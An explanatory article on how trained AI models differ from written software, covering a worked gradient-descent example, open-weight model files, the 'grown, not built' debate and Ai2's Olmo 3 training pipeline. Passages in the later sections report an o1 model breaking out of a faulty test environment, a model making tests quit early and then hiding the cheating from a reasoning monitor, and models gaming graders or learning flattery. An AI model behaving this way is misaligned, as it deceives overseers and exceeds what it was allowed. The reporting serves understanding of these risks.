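# Is Advanced AI a Different Kind of Artefact from Conventional Software, and What Do Scientists Know About Building It?

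## What is a conventional program, and what is a trained AI model?

Conventional software is a set of instructions that people write for a computer to follow. An advanced AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a very large mathematical formula whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. People write a program that adjusts these numbers automatically, over and over, until the formula does well on examples, a process called training. This is why people often say that AI is "grown, not built". Some conclude that a model is a new kind of artefact, one that its makers cannot specify, inspect or repair as they would other software. Others regard it as ordinary software with an unusual way of setting its constants. Much of the disagreement depends on how people make the two, which is easiest to see in a very small example.

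### A rule that someone wrote

A programmer writes source code in a programming language, which has exact rules about what each line does. A compiler translates that code into the elementary operations of a particular chip. The compiled file is a long string of numbers that few people could read, so an AI model is not unusual merely because it consists of numbers. But with conventional software, engineers can read the source code to find out why the compiled program behaves as it does, and they can change that behaviour by editing the source and compiling it again.

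Take a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Its working part is one line:

F = 1.8C + 32

A specification is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough to check the system against. Here it might require an answer within a hundredth of a degree for every temperature from absolute zero upwards. A bug is a fault that makes the program depart from what it should do. If the programmer types 23 instead of 32, every answer comes out nine degrees too low. A patch is a change that repairs a bug, in this case by swapping the two digits. Anyone who can do the algebra knows beforehand that the patch will raise every answer by nine degrees and do nothing else. Real programs run to thousands or millions of lines, and patches to them do go wrong, but an engineer always has lines of code to reason about.

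### The same rule, learned from examples

TensorFlow's *The Basics* (2018), a beginners' lesson for Google's machine-learning library, sets the same task. It says a conventional function would do the job, "but that wouldn't be machine learning". Instead, the model has to find the formula from five Celsius temperatures (0, 8, 15, 22 and 38) and their Fahrenheit equivalents (32, 46, 59, 72 and 100).

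The programmer still supplies the form of the answer, with two blanks in it:

F = wC + b

The blanks w and b are the model's weights, also called parameters. (Engineers often call b a bias and count it as one of the weights.) TensorFlow's *Basic training loops* describes how to train a model of exactly this form. After collecting data and defining the model, the programmer chooses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. The program then computes the loss on the data, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

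One step is short enough to do by hand. Start with w = 0 and b = 0, take the single example of 10 °C and 50 °F, and let the loss be the squared error:

loss = (50 − (10w + b))²

The model's first output is 0, so the loss is 50², or 2,500. Raising w by a tiny amount raises the output by ten times that amount and lowers the loss by 2 × 50 × 10 = 1,000 times that amount. Raising b by a tiny amount lowers the loss by 2 × 50 = 100 times that amount. So the slopes of the loss are −1,000 for w and −100 for b, and together they form the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to its slope. With a step size of 0.001, w becomes 1 and b becomes 0.1. The output is now 10.1, which is 39.9 degrees short, and the loss has dropped to about 1,592.

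Repeating that step on the same example would give weights that convert other temperatures wrongly. Each step moves w ten times as far as b, so they would settle near w = 4.95 and b = 0.495. Those weights convert 10 °C to exactly 50 °F, but they put boiling water at 495 °F. Infinitely many straight lines pass through one point, and only the other examples rule out the wrong ones. When the program averages the loss over all five examples, w jumps to about 3 within a few steps, because a steep line fits best while b is still near zero. Then w falls as b rises. At this step size, b needs between 7,000 and 8,000 steps to get within a tenth of a degree of its final value.

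Training ends near w = 1.8 and b = 32. The best fit to the lesson's five pairs is about w = 1.796 and b = 31.98, because the lesson rounds its Fahrenheit figures to whole degrees (8 °C is really 46.4 °F). As a result, the finished model puts the boiling point of water at 211.6 °F instead of 212 °F. Nobody chose that figure; it comes from weights fitted to rounded data.

People also chose the step size, which is a hyperparameter, a setting that training does not learn. The choice matters because too large a step can increase the loss. On the pair 38 °C and 100 °F alone, one step of the same size from zero would raise w to 7.6 and the output to 289, and the loss would more than triple.

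With two weights, anyone can read the rule from the trained model. The weights are close to 1.8 and 32, and a person who knows the right formula could correct the model by hand by replacing the learned value with exactly 32. This is harder in a neural network, which consists of many small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron works like this model, multiplying its inputs by weights and adding up the results. If four neurons feed four more, and those feed a last one, a network for the temperature task has 33 weights. It can convert temperatures just as well without 1.8 appearing among them, since 2 × 0.9 gives the same slope as −6 × −0.3. A patient reader could still multiply everything out and recover one straight line. Practical networks prevent this by passing the neurons' sums through a simple bend, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The bends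 let a network represent more than straight lines, but they also mean that its weights no longer reduce to a formula that fits on a page.

### From temperatures to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Gradient descent then adjusts billions of weights in the same way it adjusted w and b. Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the weights to shower knobs, with the error determining which way each one turns and how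 far.

A pretrained model continues text. Post-training, the later stages, makes it into an assistant or an agent, by further training on examples of good answers and by reward for outputs that score well. These stages have grown in importance. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in the account that heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* gives, found that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training. When the French company Mistral released its Large 4 model in autumn 2026, it credited the gains over an earlier preview to three more weeks of training by reward, as *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report, relates. (A later section follows the whole process of making a model.)

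The weights do not change once the company ships the model. IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026) explains that every user's question runs through the same numbers and only the input differs. The same input can still produce different replies, because the program that runs the model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. The program then adds that token to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one.

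### What is in the file

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers. Other companies publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Amazon joined them on 1 December 2026 with a model named Ergo, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). People can examine these downloads to see what a large model consists of.

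Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is among the largest. It has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The file list on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has 118 entries. A few are ordinary source code, such as a 23-kilobyte file for encoding text and an 11-kilobyte one for configuration. Ninety-six are weight files, most of them about 17 gigabytes, which hold tables of numbers, each labelled with its name and shape, and contain no instructions.

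The disproportion is just as plain in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model. DeepSeek's folder of code for running it is 76.3 kilobytes, about as much text as a long magazine article. DeepSeek's main list shows this folder alongside dozens of weight files of 13.9 gigabytes, each about 180,000 times the folder's size. The comparison understates the amount of code a little, because the program also relies on general-purpose libraries, which are large pieces of conventional software. But the libraries are there mostly for speed and convenience. In 2023 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a C program of about 3,000 bytes that runs GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, without any machine-learning library. The part that defines the network takes up 600 of those bytes.

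Two rival companies' models can run much the same code and still behave differently, because their numerical weights differ. LittleDesignSolution's *THIRD_PARTY_NOTICES*, a file in a copy of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, states that some of the model's code comes from DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code* page, for a later Moonshot model, still lists a 79-kilobyte file called modeling_deepseek.py beside 64 files of weights.

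The arrangement of the numbers in tables is easiest to see in an older model, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. IBM's guide describes it as 577 tables in a fixed order. The first has 50,257 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and 12,288 columns, so looking up a token gives a list of 12,288 numbers. The other 576 tables are divided into 96 layers of six. Each layer has four square tables, 12,288 on a side, and two rectangular ones, each four times as large as a square one. That makes about 174.6 billion numbers in total, usually given as "175 billion parameters", and at two bytes each they fill about 350 gigabytes. Kimi K3 has a more complicated structure. Its layers hold 896 separate blocks of weights, called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for any one token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* card, 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights are active at each step.

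A model's size on disk depends on how precisely the file stores each weight. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists versions of 2.22 terabytes, 1.17 terabytes and 626 gigabytes, or roughly two bytes, one byte and half a byte per weight. The smaller versions round the weights, which changes them slightly, but Amazon offers all three under the same name. A programmer could not round off the characters in a source file this way and expect it to compile.

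The program that does the training can be short too. In *microgpt*, Andrej Karpathy (2026) published 200 lines of Python that both train and run a small model of the GPT type. They include the data handling, the network, the calculation of gradients and the training loop, and Karpathy writes that "everything else is just efficiency". At the scale of Kimi K3, that efficiency takes teams of engineers. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a fuller version by Karpathy, which has about 8,000 lines and adds a chat page in the browser. With about $100 of rented computing, it can train a model that can hold a simple conversation. Neither program contains any rule about grammar, chemistry or politeness, so whatever a model can do in those areas comes from its weights.

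Anyone who downloads the model can inspect every number in it but still lacks what a programmer would call its source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### The model and the product

ChatGPT is a product built around a trained model, and much of that product is conventional software. Ordinary code handles accounts and passes text between the user and the model. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language, is placed before whatever the user types. Filters check requests and replies, sometimes with a second model. Tools let the model search the web or run programs. The model outputs text in an agreed format, and ordinary code runs the search or program and returns the result to the model.

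When a company publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model without the company's surrounding software. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three public tests. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, the company also warns that the safeguards in its hosted service do not come with the download, and that anyone who runs the model independently has to build replacements. The download includes any habit of refusing that was trained into the weights, but not any filters that run on Mistral's servers.

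Published test scores often blur the distinction between a model and the conventional software around it. In its notes on Hugging Face, Moonshot says it ran models inside agent programs, the conventional code that lets a model work through a long task step by step. On Moonshot's own set of 80 programming tasks, Kimi K3 scored 72.9 inside the company's program and 73.7 inside Anthropic's with the same weights, a gap small enough to be noise. The safeguards around competing models had a larger effect. On the same tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 13 fallbacks, in which the service hands the work to another model, and ten tasks ended in refusals by what Moonshot calls the "cyber guard" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a different test, Fable 5 had fallbacks in 35% of tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered its score. Mozilla gives a similar warning about a popular ranking that lists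 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks, so their scores measure the whole product rather than the model alone.

If a chatbot gives a wrong answer because the code around it fetched last year's price list, an engineer can find the faulty line and fix it that afternoon. The engineer can't do this when the wrong answer comes from the model's weights, because no line of code contains the error.

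## What does it mean to say that AI is grown and not built?

Before anyone had built a machine that warranted concern, people foresaw machines whose makers could not understand how they worked. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed what is now known as the Turing test, estimated the work needed to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He guessed that the program would need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate some sixty programmers would need fifty years, if none of their work had to be discarded. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

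His method was to program a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that the starting program could be short. The experimenter would try out one "child machine", see how well it learned, and then try another. Part of the schooling would consist of rewards and punishments, which would make the machine more or less likely to repeat whatever it had just done. Turing saw that this channel was narrow: a pupil taught only in this way can take in no more information than the number of signals it receives. (Pretraining on text gets round the limit, because every token in trillions of words corrects the model.)

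One consequence, Turing thought, was that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing used the teacher's ignorance to answer an objection he traced to the mathematician Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. That objection looks odd if the teacher does not know what the machine is doing.

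### Still software, or something else?

Andrej Karpathy's *Software 2.0* (2017) describes programming as choosing from the space of all possible programs. Someone who writes code line by line specifies a single program in that space. With a neural network, people state a goal, such as matching a set of examples or winning at Go, and write a rough skeleton that narrows the space. The computer then searches what remains for a program that works. In this analogy, the training data and the network's layout are the source code, training is the compiler, and the weights are the compiled program. By this analogy, companies that publish weights but not training data are releasing compiled programs without the source code.

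Karpathy acknowledged that people would often have to choose between a model they understood that was 90% accurate and one they did not understand that was 99% accurate. Networks could also fail silently, for instance by absorbing a bias from their data. When a network fails on a rare case, its makers add more examples of that case and train it again instead of rewriting code. But he also listed some ways in which networks are more predictable than ordinary code. A network does the same amount of calculation and uses the same amount of memory on every pass, and it cannot get stuck in an endless loop during one. He concluded that programming had changed and needed new tools, such as editors for datasets. *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering* (Trencseni, 2025) describes a third stage he has since added, in which people program a language model in English and the prompt is the source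 code.

Others argue that a model is not software at all, even though a computer stores and runs it. People also use software to edit and store photographs, they say, and a photograph is not a program. On this view, the training program and the program that runs the model are both software, but the numbers that the first produces and the second uses are a different sort of thing. The disagreement is partly about the word "software", since both sides give much the same account of how a model is made. But the word affects what people expect. Someone who buys software expects its makers to be able to list what it does, test it against that list and send a patch when it fails.

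### The scaffold and the light

The gardening language comes largely from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads a team studying the insides of models. In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compared neural networks to an alien organism that had landed on Earth with remarkable abilities. In 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said "we don't make them, we grow them". People design the architecture, which he likened to a scaffold, and the training objective, which he likened to the light that a plant grows towards. The working parts start as random numbers and take shape within the architecture as training adjusts them to meet the objective.

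A few minutes later in the same conversation, Olah compared the weights to a compiled program, which researchers must reverse-engineer to find out what it does. At least for him, this is compatible with the plant comparison, because the plant describes how a network comes about and the program describes how to study it. He concluded from both that researchers should not assume beforehand what the mechanisms are, since nobody designed them.

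Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this into an argument about policy in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), which credits Olah with the remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei wrote that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to, but that nobody can say precisely why a model summarising a financial document chose one word over another. He called this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", though his footnote lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain among the many things people understand in principle but not in detail.

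Amodei traced many of the risks of AI to this opacity, which he said makes it hard to rule out deception or to block every trick that gets a model to reveal dangerous knowledge. He thought researchers would probably have something like a reliable brain scan for models within five to ten years, but he feared that very powerful AI would arrive sooner. He therefore wanted more interpretability research, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China to give researchers more time.

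### From "grown" to "dangerous"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from almost the same description and reach a far bleaker conclusion. *Grown, Not Crafted*, the online companion to a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), grants that AIs are code running on computers. In an interview, Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares explained how he thinks they differ from other software by comparing them with the Y2K bug. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so computers would treat 2000 as 1900, but they found those instructions and changed them in time. When a chatbot threatens a reporter, its makers cannot look for a line that sets "threaten reporters" to true and change it to false. Soares said that they write instructions for the program that tunes the numbers, and that the AI is the tuned numbers.

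*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that gradient descent strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the measured behaviour, even if that builds in a drive nobody wanted. It gives flattery as a probable example, because training often rewarded models for it. If engineers crafted AIs, they could at least try to put in the goal of really helping someone. The book goes on from here to its thesis that a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, and Lawfare's review names "grown, not crafted" as one of the core sources of danger behind that thesis.

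Soares acknowledged that calling AI "grown" does not prove his argument by itself. He told Mounk that he also has to explain why a trained system would act as if it wanted anything, and why its wants would be bad for people. He answered the first question with a case from 2024. OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking test in which it had to steal files from several servers, but the testers had mistakenly left one server switched off. According to Soares, the model found a way out of the test environment, started the server and made it send the file. He regards this as an early form of goal-directed behaviour, which he says comes "for free" with training to solve problems. A reader can accept his account of tuned numbers and still think that one model's persistence in a faulty test is thin evidence for the rest of his argument.

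Jack Clark (2025), another co-founder of Anthropic, called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he gave in Berkeley that October. He too spoke of putting a scaffold in the ground and watching something grow that no one could have designed. In a preamble to the published speech, Clark wrote that his argument does not depend on whether AI systems are sentient, only on something complex going on inside them that people can neither fully explain nor predict. He thought some fear was appropriate, but was optimistic that people could make the technology work for them, and he urged the public to press companies for data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving systems.

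Olah drew a further lesson in May 2026, when he spoke at the Vatican as Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical on AI. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*, he said that engineers understand an airplane because they designed every part of it, whereas models grow out of an enormous inheritance of human writing. He inferred that computer scientists should not decide alone what character a model ought to have, and that people from philosophy, religion and the wider public should have a say. That autumn, in *AI can't just be built. It must be taught*, Kim Dae-shik, a professor at the South Korean university KAIST, observed that even developers cannot predict with certainty how their models will answer. He compared the problem to the old one of raising children well, an idea close to Turing's classroom.

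### What the metaphor leaves out

People have used the phrase to support a research programme, export controls, a forecast of extinction and an appeal to the Church, so it cannot be very exact. Trott has used it too and has mixed feelings about it. He thinks it conveys well that people can make something without fully understanding it. A gardener chooses the soil, the seed and the amount of water but does not direct the growth, and engineers are in a similar position with data, architecture and objective. But Trott points out that people understand plenty of things less well than a toaster oven, and the metaphor does not specify what is unknown about a model or why.

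Engineers do know how training works and what arithmetic a finished model performs. Outsiders don't know some things about ChatGPT only because OpenAI keeps them secret. Its staff presumably know the model's weights and training data.

Trott finds two real gaps in what researchers understand. The first is that they have no theory for predicting which abilities training will produce. A model that learns to predict words also becomes sensitive to grammar, to whether an event is plausible, and even to what a character in a story knows, though nobody trained it for these directly. Researchers have only hypotheses about why these abilities appear. The second gap is that researchers know all the arithmetic and can observe the behaviour, but mostly do not know which parts of the arithmetic produce which behaviour. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, they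 still have no explanation even though they can read every parameter and record the output of every component, which is more than any neuroscientist can do for a brain.

Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers that people train to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes. It learns to do this, but to their surprise it also learns to drive. Its makers can see every cog, but they don't know why training it to emit fumes also taught it to drive, or which cogs do the steering. In plain terms, Trott says, engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but not always why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them.

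The comparison with plants is misleading in some ways. A network usually stays the same size during training, which only changes the values of weights that were there from the start. Researchers can also copy a trained model exactly, or stop it and measure every part, which a gardener can't do with a tomato plant.

### Five claims inside one phrase

"Grown, not built" combines at least five claims. Some can be true of a system when others are false, so each needs its own evidence. Nobody chose the 211.6 °F that the small temperature model gives for boiling water, yet anyone can read its rule, predict its answers and correct it by hand. By contrast, a company that has lost the source code of an old program can hardly read the program's instructions, even though people wrote all of them.

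1. Nobody wrote the behaviour. Training sets the weights, but people choose the data and the rewards, so the question is how much of a finished model's behaviour goes back to a decision that somebody made.

2. The makers cannot foresee the behaviour in detail. Soares told Mounk that with a new model "you've just got to run it and see", while Turing expected the teacher to manage some prediction. Forecasts made before training, set beside what the model later does, can show who is nearer the truth.

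3. The makers cannot read the behaviour in the finished model. They have all the numbers, so the difficulty is one of explanation. A good explanation would start from the weights and correctly say what the model will do with inputs that nobody has tried.

4. The makers cannot check the behaviour against a specification. For the temperature program, one sentence says what counts as a correct answer. For a helpful answer to any question in any language, someone would first have to write such a statement and then show that the model meets it beyond the cases in the test.

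5. The makers cannot repair one part without disturbing others. If the claim is right, a model offers nothing like the two-digit patch to the temperature program, and training it out of one bad habit may alter its behaviour on subjects that nobody thought to test.

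## How is an advanced model made, and which parts do people decide?

The makers of ChatGPT and Claude publish little about how they train their models, so it is hard to judge from those models whether anyone wrote their behaviour. A few laboratories publish all of their training text, code and logs, along with copies of the weights saved during training. One of the best-documented models is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they made the model in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

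Other open models have come out since Olmo 3. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute IFM published a family of models with up to 375 billion weights, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five small models that Ai2 released in November, the largest with 2.7 billion weights. Olmo 3 is far smaller than Kimi K3, but its makers went through the same broad stages as the large companies.

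### Choosing the text

Ai2 began with 104 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of public pages, which gave it 252.6 billion documents. It used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in which a language detector found no English. This removed 84.6% of the documents. Two-thirds of the remainder were exact copies, and nearly a quarter of the rest were near-copies. Removing these left 9.7 billion documents, about one in 26 of the original number.

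People chose all of these rules, and some have effects that any user would notice, such as the model's strong bias towards English. Their judgement of quality had a less obvious effect. Ai2 trained a small program to score every page by how closely it resembled good examples, which included conversations between users and chatbots, and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The bad examples were ordinary web pages, so pages that read like helpful answers scored well. The team discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. As a result, the data favoured explanatory prose before anyone trained the model to be an assistant.

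The team set the share of each topic by experiment rather than by hand. It trained many tiny models, each with 30 million weights, on different mixtures of the material. Then it fitted an equation that related the mixture to the test results, and used the equation to search for the best mixture. The resulting mixture had far more science and software than the web does, and more Python than Java. When the team tried the new web mixture on models with a billion weights, the average result improved, but results on 13 of 54 tests got slightly worse.

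People chose the tests used to calculate the proportions. When Ettinger and colleagues switched to tests that emphasised maths, coding or question answering, the same procedure produced mixtures that favoured those abilities.

The finished mixture has 5.93 trillion tokens, about 76% of them from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. Many of the PDFs contained personal details, so the team decided to keep only the types of document that people write for the public. For example, it kept conference papers that gave their authors' names and employers, but removed bank statements. The team used Google's Gemma 3 models to sort the PDFs and removed about 5% of them.

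### The design and the long run

A program called a tokeniser splits all this text into tokens. Ai2 reused the tokeniser from its previous model, OLMo 2. That tokeniser derives from an OpenAI one, so its vocabulary largely reflects OpenAI's decisions.

The architecture also follows OLMo 2 closely. It is a transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, in which an operation called attention lets the calculation for each token use information from earlier tokens. Attention over long texts takes a lot of computation, so Ai2 limited it to a window of 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers. The team also set the hyperparameters, including the step size, which rose to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps and then fell gradually to about a tenth of that. The peak was twice the smaller model's, which Ettinger and colleagues call unintuitive, though the larger model also used twice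 as much text per step. These choices are written in ordinary code and settings that anyone can read and change.

During pretraining, the training program adjusted all 32 billion weights after each batch of about 8 million tokens, between 650,000 and 700,000 times in all. Nobody at Ai2 picked the value of any weight, or assigned one layer to grammar and another to chemistry. During the six weeks this took, the team could not easily tell how good the model was, because test scores depend heavily on the current step size. To get a steadier reading, they averaged four saved copies of the weights, taken 1,000 steps apart, and tested the result.

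### Changing one thing at a time

Mid-training follows pretraining. It is a shorter run on text the team picked to strengthen particular abilities. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens. More than half came from sources the team lists as synthetic, mostly text that other AI models had written or rewritten. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote out reasoning for maths and programming problems, and GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions.

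Ai2 relied on ablations to decide what went into this mix. These are experiments that compare versions of a model trained with a single difference. In its standard low-compute test, the team trained on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset and 5 billion of web text, and compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For maths, it used 80 short runs to test 25 sources and kept five.

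Chat data normally contains special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and Ai2 ran an ablation to decide whether to keep them. With the markers, the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49.4 to zero, because the model had begun to put the markers in its own output and the scoring program could not read its answers correctly. A version with the same chat layout but ordinary text in place of the markers scored 46.0. The fall to zero was therefore caused by the markers themselves, which had not appeared in pretraining, and Ai2 left them out until the next stage.

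Another ablation measured how much improving one ability weakens others. The team trained one version without any maths, code or reasoning data, and it scored 27.5 on maths and 78.1 on multiple-choice questions outside science. A version heavy in maths, code and reasoning data, but without question-and-answer data, scored 60.8 and 69.6 on the same tests. Ai2's final mix scored 57.3 and 77.4. The team could have raised the maths score further by accepting a measured loss in general knowledge, but chose not to.

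Surprisingly, training on leaked test questions did not always raise a model's score. All of GSM8K had leaked into the training data, but when Ai2 trained matched versions of a model with and without the leaked test material, the version without it did better on GSM8K. Researchers at Stanford had seen the same effect with their own model, Marin, and attributed it to the leaked questions having a different format from the real test. On some other tests, including a reading test called DROP, removing leaked material lowered the score, as expected.

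Licences also affected the choice of data. A public dataset of rewritten code had raised the score on a programming test by 10.3 points. Ai2 wanted data with a more permissive licence, so it made its own version, which raised the score by only 5.0 points for the same amount of text.

Ablations can mislead, because small models score no better than chance on hard tests. Ai2 got round this by measuring how much probability the models gave to the correct answer. Whether a finding will hold in a much larger model is a separate problem, which researchers study using scaling laws. Luck also affects the results. The team ran the final mid-training twice with different random seeds, arbitrary numbers that determine such things as the order of the data, and then averaged the two sets of weights. In maths, the averaged model scored 2.9 points higher than one run and 1.6 points higher than the other,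 so two runs with the same recipe differed by 1.3 points because of their seeds.

### Examples, preferences and rewards

Post-training turned the base model into Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team began with supervised training, in which the model learned to predict complete worked answers to questions just as it had learned to predict web pages. Next, the team used pairs of answers to the same question and trained the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

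People chose the questions, the examples and the scoring method. In the supervised stage, a person or another model also wrote the answers that Olmo 3 learned to imitate. In reinforcement learning, people supply a way to tell good results from bad ones but not the wording or reasoning of the answer, so training determines much more of how the model reaches it.

Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training, particularly reinforcement learning, is less developed, so they had to find good settings by experiment. They ran the supervised stage four times with different step sizes and compared the results. The whole procedure worked well. On AIME 2025, a hard American school maths competition, OLMo 2's 32-billion-weight assistant scored 0.9%, while Olmo 3.1 Think, after extra reinforcement learning, scored 78.1%. The two models have much the same architecture, so most of the difference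 must come from the data and the later stages of training.

| Stage | What went in | Time and computing | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 | A model that continues text |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs | 1.5 days, 512 GPUs per run | A model better at maths, code and questions |
| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | 1 day on 1,024 GPUs | A model that handles 65,536 tokens at once, up from 8,192 |
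| Supervised examples | Worked answers with reasoning | 2 days; four runs on 256 GPUs each | A model that reasons before answering |
| Preference pairs | Better and worse answers | 18 hours of training on 64 GPUs per run, spread over several days | A model that favours better answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems and a way to score answers | 5 days | Olmo 3 Think |
| Further reinforcement learning | More of the same | 21 days on 224 GPUs | Olmo 3.1 Think |

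Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which are chips that do many multiplications at once. The work took about 56 days from the start of training to the tests, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU per hour. That figure excludes the further 21 days, salaries, and the research to develop the recipe, which the team did on models with 7 billion weights or fewer.

### When a run goes wrong

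A run on a thousand chips rarely goes smoothly. At Ai2's reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, pretraining should have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours. It took about 977,000, so crashes, restarts and slow stretches used up roughly a fifth of the computing time. Reinforcement learning lost at least another day to instability. Larger clusters fail more often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori et al., 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. It attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Teams save the weights often so that, after a fault, they can replace the broken machine and resume from the last copy.

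Loss spikes are harder to explain. The model's error, after falling for weeks, suddenly jumps and sometimes does not recover. Chowdhery and colleagues (2022), in *PaLM*, saw this about 20 times while training Google's largest model of that year. They restarted from a copy of the weights saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not return. Training on the same batches from a different saved copy caused no spike, so the spikes seemed to require a particular batch and a particular state of the weights together, but the engineers had no full explanation. Ai2 has tried to prevent spikes, and its report on OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), lists changes to the architecture for stability among the main contributions.

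In reinforcement learning, a model's scores can rise because it has found a way to earn reward without doing the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned, while training on programming tasks, to make the test program quit early so that no test could fail. A second model detected this by reading the first one's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

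The problem persists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression of the finished model, formed without access to its training records. Companies sometimes stop a training run for safety reasons. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, and strengthened its testing and monitoring during the pause.

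### What outsiders are not told

CNA notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the data and techniques behind their models. Outsiders therefore do not know how OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-6.2 Astra or what it rewarded during training, though people inside the company can look this up.

Olmo 3 helps to separate this secrecy from real gaps in knowledge, because Ai2 has kept almost nothing back. Anyone can find out which documents the model was trained on and repeat the ablations. Experts do not know the answers to the questions that remain, such as exactly what changed in the weights when the maths score rose.

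Even so, some of Olmo 3's training data comes from closed laboratories. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generated part of the reasoning text it was trained on, and Ai2 has published that text but cannot publish how OpenAI trained those models. If Olmo 3 has picked up a behaviour from the text, a researcher can trace it back only as far as the dataset.

### The share of the work that AI does

AI systems now do a good part of this work themselves at the largest companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which it published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often its coding agents finish a research task without help. Between March and October the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It depends heavily on the type of task. (The figures for technical questions and for environments come from *ИИ-агенты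 OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same publication.)

| Task | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

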